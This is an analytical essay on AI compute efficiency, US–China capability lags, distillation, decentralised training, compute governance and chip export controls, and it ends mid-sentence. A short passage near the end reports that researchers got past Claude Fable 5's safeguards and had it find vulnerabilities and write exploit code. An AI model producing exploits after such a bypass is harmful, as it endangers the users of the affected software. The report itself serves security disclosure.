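*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how AI capability can spread while computing power is concentrated. When a developer spends a sum *i* on training compute, hardware determines how many operations the money buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and training methods determine how well the resulting model performs, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Performance is therefore *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Chips and methods both improve, so the same sum buys better performance each year.

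In their example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall, or about 3.8-fold a year. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the computing needed about every nine months. Together, these two causes would produce a similar fall of about 3.6-fold a year.

These improvements make a fixed level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford to reach it (the access effect). They also let a fixed budget buy a better model (the performance effect), which helps large developers too. By the time a university can afford last year's best model, the largest developer has moved on to a better one. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers and later almost everywhere.

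Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show the access effect in language models. GPT-4 took about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2023 and scores 126 on the Epoch index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, just over a quarter as much, and scored 148 in January 2026.

The leaders' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them no longer brings useful improvement. Language models have shown no such ceiling overall, but they can reach one on a particular task. For example, a model that already translates routine letters without mistakes cannot get much better at it.

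In the simplest form of their argument, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. They then drop each assumption. Large developers have increased their budgets faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, both of which widen the gap. Published weights narrow it, because someone with hardly any budget can use a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

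### How long the lag should be

A simple formula gives the lag one would expect from compute alone. Suppose growing compute budgets and better methods together multiply every developer's effective training compute by *G* each year, and a follower has 1/*r* as much compute as the leader. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown *r*-fold. That takes *L* years, where *G*^*L* = *r*, so

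*L* = ln *r* / ln *G*.

If, for illustration, budgets grow 2.5-fold a year and better methods triple the effect of each operation over the same period, *G* is 7.5. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then trail by ln 10 / ln 7.5 = 1.14 years, or about 14 months.

Because of the logarithm, large differences in compute produce fairly small lags. Halving the follower's compute adds only about four months, whether the follower started with a third of the leader's compute or a thirtieth. Faster progress also shortens the lag. If *G* rose to 30, the developer with a tenth of the compute would trail by eight months instead of 14, but the difference in effective compute would still be tenfold. When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can therefore mean a large gap in ability.

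Kimi K2.5 was trained with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, which Epoch marks as speculative. With *G* at 7.5, the formula gives a lag of just over 14 months, but Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, less than the margin of error, in under six months.

### Why the observed lag is shorter

The comparison may use the wrong ratio. A final training run uses only a small part of a developer's research compute, and Parrack estimates that the leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the total compute of the leading Chinese one. With *r* at 3.5, the formula gives 7.5 months, which is close to what CAISI measured. If total compute is the right measure, little discrepancy remains to be explained, except on public tests.

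Total compute matters less to a follower than to the leader, because much of the leader's compute goes into experiments that fail. A follower can skip many of these experiments if it knows what worked. Some of that knowledge is public. According to Stanford HAI, many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's open Llama model and its design. Chinese developers have since published their own papers and model weights, which other followers can use.

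American developers now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that new methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs. But even a release without these details proves that an ability is possible and lets competitors study how the product behaves.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the most disputed explanation. The weaker model learns from examples of good answers instead of having to discover them by trial and error. Companies commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but American developers object when competitors use it on theirs.

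In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic later made similar accusations against Alibaba and Z.ai. In July a senior White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026).

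The accusers have an interest in the matter, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the student models learned. If exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, 16 million would total 80 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the roughly 15 trillion that a large model may process in its main training. That is far too little to replace the main training, but it could make a real difference in the later stages, where developers use a relatively small amount of high-quality material to teach a model to reason or to work as an agent.

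The timing also suggests that Fable 5 played a limited role in Kimi K3's training. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before Kimi K3 and was unavailable for part of that time, because Anthropic withdrew it in June after a US export order. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training, though it may have learned from earlier Claude models for much longer.

The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than the American models. This is plausible, because a distilled model learns little about subjects its teacher refuses to discuss, and the public versions of American models refuse many questions about hacking. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking.

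Distillation can keep a follower close behind, but it is a poor way to get ahead because the student model depends on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation explains much of the short lag, the lag would grow once American companies got better at detecting and blocking the accounts used for it, whereas blocking them would change little if public knowledge and good engineering explain most of the lag. The public evidence does not settle the question, though the small amount of text involved points towards public knowledge and engineering.

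### What it costs to run a model

Falling costs are spreading the use of AI even faster than its development. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate covers the cost of running trained models, not of training them, so it is not a value for *G*. In one example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

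Mozilla found a much slower fall in list prices. The lowest price for a GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Mozilla tracks the price per token at one fairly low level of ability, while Epoch tracks the cost of reaching a certain score, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that being able to run a foreign model cheaply does not give a country the capacity to train one. Running the best open models also takes expensive equipment. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Those chips would cost about $1.4 million at the rough price of $40,000 each used earlier for smuggled servers. Many universities and almost all governments could afford one such installation, but not the thousands they would need to serve a large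 population.

Smaller models need much less hardware. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten index points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the leading models had a year or less before.

### What countries have built

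Outside the United States and China, governments are backing at least 50 language-model projects, according to a Center for a New American Security index described in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Of the 40 projects that disclose how they built their models, 17 trained from scratch, 19 started from someone else's open weights, and four did both. So 23 of the 40 have used outside weights at least once.

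A Swiss public consortium trained Apertus from scratch on a national supercomputer and released it in September 2025, publishing the weights, data and training code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Kimi K2.5 used. A small, rich country can therefore obtain as much training compute as a leading open model needed. But Apertus was much less capable than Kimi K2.5, which suggests that Switzerland lacked methods and experience more than chips. The Swiss team also used only data it could publish, which probably reduced the model's performance.

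Singapore has moved from training its own model to adapting open ones. The national programme AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, from scratch in 2023. For later versions it adapted Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. This is sensible if the aim is a good model in Indonesian or Thai, because most of the cost of building a model goes into general abilities that do not depend on the language.

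The United Arab Emirates has both trained its own models and built on foreign ones. A state institute trained the Falcon models from scratch, and in 2025 an Emirati university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen. Even a state with money and chips may therefore prefer to start from foreign weights when it wants a strong model quickly.

People who adapt open models increasingly start with Chinese ones. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese models were the base for 10% of new adapted models in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, while the EU's share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese model families accounted for 60.5% of open-model use in research papers that used a single family.

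The people who adapt the models are more dispersed. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the share of its downloads attributed to developers unaffiliated with a company or university rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, mostly because they compressed and modified models that larger organisations had trained. Many more people in more places now work on capable models, but they depend on a handful of companies to train the original ones. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, existing copies would still work, but by Raschka's figures the best new open model would be American and about six months behind the frontier, twice the current gap.

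## Can a frontier model be trained in many places at once?

Countries and small developers would depend less on those few companies if they could pool their chips and train a large model together. Decentralised training means training one model on chips at distant sites joined by ordinary internet links. Several groups have done this since 2024, but their largest run used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Large AI companies are developing similar methods to link their own data centres, which raises different questions for governments.

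### Why chips usually sit close together

At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and make a small change to every weight. For a large job, developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a share of the batch. Each group works out its own changes. All the groups must then average their changes before the next step to keep the copies identical.

Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and the change to each parameter takes two bytes. Every site must send 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, after each step. Over a link of one gigabit a second, that takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the calculations for a step take ten seconds, the chips are idle more than 99% of the time.

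Links inside a data centre are much faster. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put them at hundreds of gigabytes a second within a server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. At 50 gigabytes a second, the same exchange takes four seconds, and developers can avoid much of that delay by sending some changes while the chips are still computing others.

Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) by ordinary methods would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

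A broken machine can also hold up ordinary training, because no group can start the next step until all have finished the previous one. Meta's largest Llama 3 model was trained on 16,384 H100s in one cluster, and the run still had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Training on a network of strangers' computers, whose owners may switch them off at any time, would stop far more often.

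### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way round the problem in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), lets each site work alone for long stretches:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for perhaps 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference contains everything its copy has learned in that stretch.
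4. The sites average their differences.
5. Each site uses the average to update the shared starting weights, and the next round begins from there.

If the sites start from weights *θ* and site *m* ends with *θₘ*, the average difference across *M* sites is Δ = (1/*M*) Σ(*θ* − *θₘ*). Subtracting Δ from *θ* would give the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), training with eight workers did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

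DiLoCo makes it manageable to train the 100-billion-parameter model over the same link. If the sites compress each parameter's change to four bits, an update is 50 gigabytes and takes 400 seconds to send. They send one only every 500 steps, or 5,000 seconds, so the exchange takes about 8% as long as the training.

This example counts the transfer in one direction only. Counting upload and download separately, as Epoch AI does, would double the figure from 8% to 16%. The example also leaves out the time spent compressing updates and waiting for the slowest site, and it assumes that each site can finish a step in ten seconds. If a step covers a million tokens, that takes about 150 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, so each site would be a small data centre.

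Later methods cut the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips hardly have to wait. Another method sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later rounds. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every value at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction.

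The main drawback of training across many sites is that the model learns less from the same amount of compute, and this gets worse as sites are added. Epoch AI estimates from the experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the same pattern held for 10,000 sites, they would need about six times as much compute as a single site, but nobody has tested this at anything near that scale.

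### The largest public runs

Four runs stand out for their size or openness. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B follow from the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10²² | Approved partners on several continents, up to 14 machines with 8 H100s each |
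| Consilience | Nous Research, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 3×10²³ | Approved partners |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI (Templar network), March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 5×10²³ | Anyone with 8 B200s or more; at least 70 participants, up to 20 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3×10²² | Anyone with a good enough graphics card; 330 machines, about 60 at a time |

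Covenant-72B is the largest of the first three and by far the best. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing. Covenant-72B's score is slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 came out in July 2023, 32 months before the volunteers reached its level. Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it looked a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

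Covenant-72B's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues say each participant's downloads were limited to 500 megabits a second, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. With 146-fold compression, an update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 20 of them at that speed would take more than ten minutes. The limit may apply to each of a participant's eight chips, in which case the download would take about 80 seconds and each participant's connection was much faster than most homes have.

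Pluralis-8B came closer to using ordinary people's computers. Pluralis split the model into seven stages, so that each contributor had to hold only one, and compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, yet training continued at 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. Computers at only 612 internet addresses asked to join, and Pluralis admitted 208 of them.

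After Covenant AI left the Templar network, the remaining participants renamed it Teutonic and announced a model with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). The model they released in August had 8.6 billion. It came from a contest in which participants took the current best version, trained it on their own machines however they liked, and submitted the result, which became the new best version if it was measurably better at predicting text. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports 203 such replacements in 70 days and an MMLU score of 75.3%, higher than Covenant-72B's, but does not say whether anyone checked the training data for test questions. A contest like this needs almost no communication between participants, but the model must be small enough for each of them to train on their own machines.

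Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, is easier to spread out. Distant machines can make the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only text. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The resulting model, INTELLECT-2, seems to have been slightly worse than the original, though *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that the decentralised method may not be the cause. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

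### How far internet training could grow

Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B and 16,000 times as much as training Pluralis-8B. Even Kimi K2.5, which used little compute for such a capable model, took about 12 times as much as Covenant-72B. The gap in hardware is wider: a group of twenty participants with eight B200s each has about 370 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 has 1.1 million.

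In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Growth in decentralised runs seems to have slowed in 2026. To stay on the 20-fold trend, a successor to Covenant-72B that December would have to use about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, but the later models from Pluralis and Teutonic are much smaller than Covenant-72B.

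Epoch AI thinks the methods could be combined to train far larger models over the internet, and that the harder problem is finding enough chips. To see how large a network might become, it looked at two existing ones:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4×10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days that would come to about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took. Simulating proteins is very different work from training a model, so this is only a guide to the size of the network.
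- The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3×10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs have room to grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their fast growth could last another three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8. Runs growing at that pace would reach their limit well before the five and a half years needed to catch up, which further supports Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralised runs will not reach the frontier this decade.

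The comparison with Bitcoin also makes decentralised training look more feasible than it is, because miners earn money they can spend at once, while a share in a half-trained model is worth little. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading decentralised training startups had raised about $145 million in total. Colossus 2 cost around 250 times as much.

Volunteers have a better chance of reaching a fixed level of capability than of matching the frontier, since better methods and cheaper chips help them too. But anyone who wants a capable model can now download one far better than any that volunteers have trained. Decentralised training would matter much more if companies stopped publishing weights.

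### One company, several states or volunteers

Three different arrangements use these methods, and people often confuse them. In the first, one company links its own data centres. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart the sites were. Companies usually do this to get enough electricity, since each site can draw on a different part of the grid.

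Google has gone furthest in publishing its methods. In its newer version of DiLoCo, a coordinating program merges the updates that have arrived without waiting for late ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a simulated run on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. The new method kept 88% of the computing time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop broken chips and carry on. In real tests, its models of up to 9 billion parameters were as good as those trained the ordinary way. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

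These models are much smaller than frontier models, but a company with fast private fibre does not need to compress its updates as heavily. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* found that a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

A company that splits a run this way is still easy to find, and so are its sites. A rule applied to each site separately might not cover the run, but a regulator could correct this by adding up all the compute a company uses for one model. If the sites were in several countries, the governments would have to compare figures, because each would see only part of the run.

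The second arrangement, in which several states pool public machines, has yet to produce a large model, but it could supply a lot of computing power. If ten countries each ran 10,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they would do about 3.4×10²⁶ operations, two-thirds as many as Grok 4's training took. Splitting the run across ten sites would make it less efficient, so the model would be about as good as one trained with 2.2×10²⁶ operations at a single site. The chips would cost about $4 billion at $40,000 each. The countries would also have to agree on one model and give it 100 days on machines that their scientists want for other work, and they would need people with experience of very large runs.

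An advantage of such a project over a shared data centre is that, as Kryś and colleagues point out, each participant can train on its own data without sending it abroad, so hospitals or archives might contribute records that cannot legally leave the country. The governments would have no trouble identifying the run, because they would be running it themselves. They would have to settle whose rules applied to the finished model, since every site would hold a full copy.

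Only the third arrangement, volunteers joining from anywhere, resembles what the writers of the 2010s foresaw. It is the hardest to govern with a rule based on sites, because no single site is large and participants come and go. If a run were fully peer-to-peer, a government would have nobody to order to stop it. But Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised, and the 2026 runs still had obvious points of control. Pluralis decided who could join, could expel any machine by declining to renew its credentials, and ran about 44 of the roughly 104 machines that held parts of the model. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through a storage service run by one American company, Cloudflare.

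### Could someone hide a frontier run?

Several writers have warned that these methods will weaken rules that depend on finding large data centres. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* makes this argument against compute thresholds, which place legal duties on developers who use more than a certain amount of training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", and says that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs.

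The most practical worry is that a developer might split a training run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a modest-sized customer. A cloud company might notice a customer regularly sending large amounts of data to the same outside addresses, but INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only about once every 38 minutes, and a developer could make the pattern less regular. Cloud companies would probably have to share information about their customers to detect such a run reliably.

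A legal threshold on total compute still applies to a training run split across sites. The difficulty is detecting the run, and how hard it is to hide depends a good deal on cost. Suppose a government must register every site with more than 1,000 H100s, and a developer wants to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days using only smaller sites. At a single site, the run would take about 146,000 H100s operating at 40% of their maximum speed. If Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from splitting a run holds for hundreds of sites, the split run would need about 490 sites with 1,000 H100s each, and the chips would cost about $20 billion instead of $6 billion.

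Each of those sites would use little more electricity than a large office building, so a search for big data centres would miss them all. The developer would still have to buy 490,000 chips, and hundreds of people would have to install and maintain them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) therefore recommends tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting the memory and computing power a cluster may have without registration.

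Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* similarly argues that the shortage of chips, the cost and the visible work of laying fibre make a secret frontier run unlikely for now, though this may not last. Kryś and colleagues add that low-communication methods change where a developer can use chips without reducing how many it needs. Developers still need the fast memory that makes up much of a chip's cost, and the largest companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers discover. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful.

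These replies are convincing for a private developer in a country that enforces its rules, but weaker if a government is helping to hide the run. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have brought more computing power into China than the hidden run would need. However, that took several years, and most buyers probably had little need to hide the chips once they arrived.

Volunteers have already trained a model below the frontier, using about 5×10²³ FLOP, without any large data centre, so inspectors who look only for large sites may miss runs below that size. A training network as big as Folding@home at its peak would raise that limit to about the compute used to train GPT-4.

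## What can the United States and China control that other countries cannot?

Volunteers can now train a model comparable to those of mid-2023 without a large data centre, but training a frontier model still takes more than a hundred thousand chips running for months. A government that can count those chips, or refuse to supply them, can control frontier development in a way that no government can control code or ideas. The United States has far more of this power than any other country, and China comes second.

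### Why regulators look to compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute has four properties that data, code and skill mostly lack:

- Governments can detect it, because a large cluster needs a big building and a great deal of power.
- They can count it, in chips or in FLOP.
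- They can keep it from a particular user.
- Very few companies supply it.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compared AI chips with nuclear equipment, which governments have controlled for decades. Each type of dual-use equipment listed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield expected rules on frontier training to apply to five to ten companies, since nobody else could afford the training runs.

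Belfield proposed that governments let a developer build up a large stock of chips only if it accepts oversight. The developer would give notice of each frontier run, protect the weights from theft and let outsiders test the model before release. Auditors would also look for undeclared runs, and one proposed method lets them do so without learning anything about the work itself. They send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

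Belfield accepted that the argument would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, if developers found much more efficient methods, or if distributed training advanced. More efficient methods have already weakened the argument for any fixed level of capability, though it still holds for the most advanced models. Kimi K2.5 is far better than GPT-4 and took just over a quarter of the compute to train, so a rule based on training compute that covered every model as good as GPT-4 in 2023 would miss many such models now.

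### Who holds which power

A government can act on a developer through its headquarters, its data centres, its chip supply or its customers' access to the finished model.

| Power over | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Home of the leading closed models | Home of the best open models |
| Data centres | About 72% of the world's AI compute | About 10% |
| Chip supply | Can require licences for most advanced chips, including those made in Taiwan | Can refuse imports and withhold minerals such as gallium |
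| Access to models | Can order American companies to cut off users | Can bar services at home, and could stop new open releases but not recall old ones |

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control chips that never enter the country. It extends US licensing to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, which makers of advanced chips can hardly avoid using. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could also restrict the supply, since their companies make the chips, the memory and the EUV machines.

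China has less control over the semiconductor supply chain than the United States does. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks, so a trade war over chips would probably hurt China more.

### US export controls on chips since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the bureau tightened the limits to cover those too.

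In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau extended the controls to most of the world. With some exceptions, this AI Diffusion Rule would have required sellers to get licences to supply anywhere except 18 allies, and most countries would have had a quota of computing power, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). The rule also placed the first controls on model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Replacing it took 18 months. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

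Meanwhile, the administration reopened part of the Chinese market in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the seller must show that the sale will not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product.

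In the same week, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips bound for customers outside the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Together, the two measures let the government collect a quarter of the value of chips bound for China, because those chips come from Taiwan but must enter the United States for testing.

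By May about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, had permission to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs* (2026) reported that Beijing had told customs officials to block the chips. A few large companies later got roughly 10,000 each. In November Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming none would come from data-centre chips for China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

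The rule that replaced the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals mainly with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that anyone who ships advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence even without such knowledge, unless the buyer is an American company.

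The bureau defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips would take seven months to repeat the final training of Kimi K2.5 and more than 50 years to repeat Grok 4's. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan is about 45 times the limit.

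The limit also applies to the combined total of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by splitting a training run among one cloud company's sites. The developer could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected companies, but a frontier run would take hundreds of such contracts.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". US officials cannot inspect a data centre in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent, but they can deny it the next generation of chips, and a cloud company that cannot buy new chips will soon lose its customers. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in about the first two weeks of the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*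 (2026).

The rule's one exception, which may prove large, is that online retailers and social media companies do not need a licence for systems that recommend products or posts. Alibaba and ByteDance run some of the world's largest recommendation systems and also train language models, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which purpose a cluster serves.

### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

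Chinese developers' behavior suggests that the export controls are more than a minor inconvenience. They have bought smuggled chips and rented others abroad, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips after it failed to complete a training run on Huawei's.

The controls are only one reason these developers have less compute than American ones. They also have much less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even without the controls, they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals.

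The controls seem to have had a modest effect on the quality of Chinese models. These models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If the leading Chinese developer would have had twice as much compute without the controls, the earlier illustrative formula suggests that they account for about four of those seven months.

Export controls are better at limiting how much AI China can deploy than at keeping its best models far behind, because a company with half as many chips can run only half as many copies of its model.

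Critics say the controls have pushed China to make its own chips. Nvidia and Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, were leading advocates of selling to China instead. BIS argued similarly in January 2026 that H200 sales would strengthen American technology. The critics' best evidence is Beijing's decision to block those chips, which shows that it now prefers domestic chips even when better ones are available.

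By the same formula, China's preference for domestic chips slows its frontier developers only slightly. Even if imports raised a Chinese developer's compute by 30%, its lag would shrink by about seven weeks. Beijing may well consider that delay acceptable if it gives Huawei a secure market.

However, China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and set up a large state investment fund for semiconductors in 2014. The controls gave Chinese companies a new reason to buy from Huawei, but separate controls on manufacturing equipment and memory hold Huawei's output to a small fraction of Nvidia's. So far the controls have probably deprived China of more compute than they have led it to produce. That could change in the 2030s if China learns to make EUV machines.

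### The directive of June 2026

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could also cut off access to finished models. Anthropic had released its newest model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. The partners used Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order that sets up voluntary government review of frontier models before release |
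| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick orders Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person can use either model. Anthropic withdraws both worldwide |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts selected organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

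Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the order did not require that.

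The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that many, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the government has not published its own evidence. But if Anthropic is right, the order made an American model unavailable worldwide while a Chinese model that could find the same vulnerabilities stayed available.

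The law firm Mayer Brown set out the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on two provisions:

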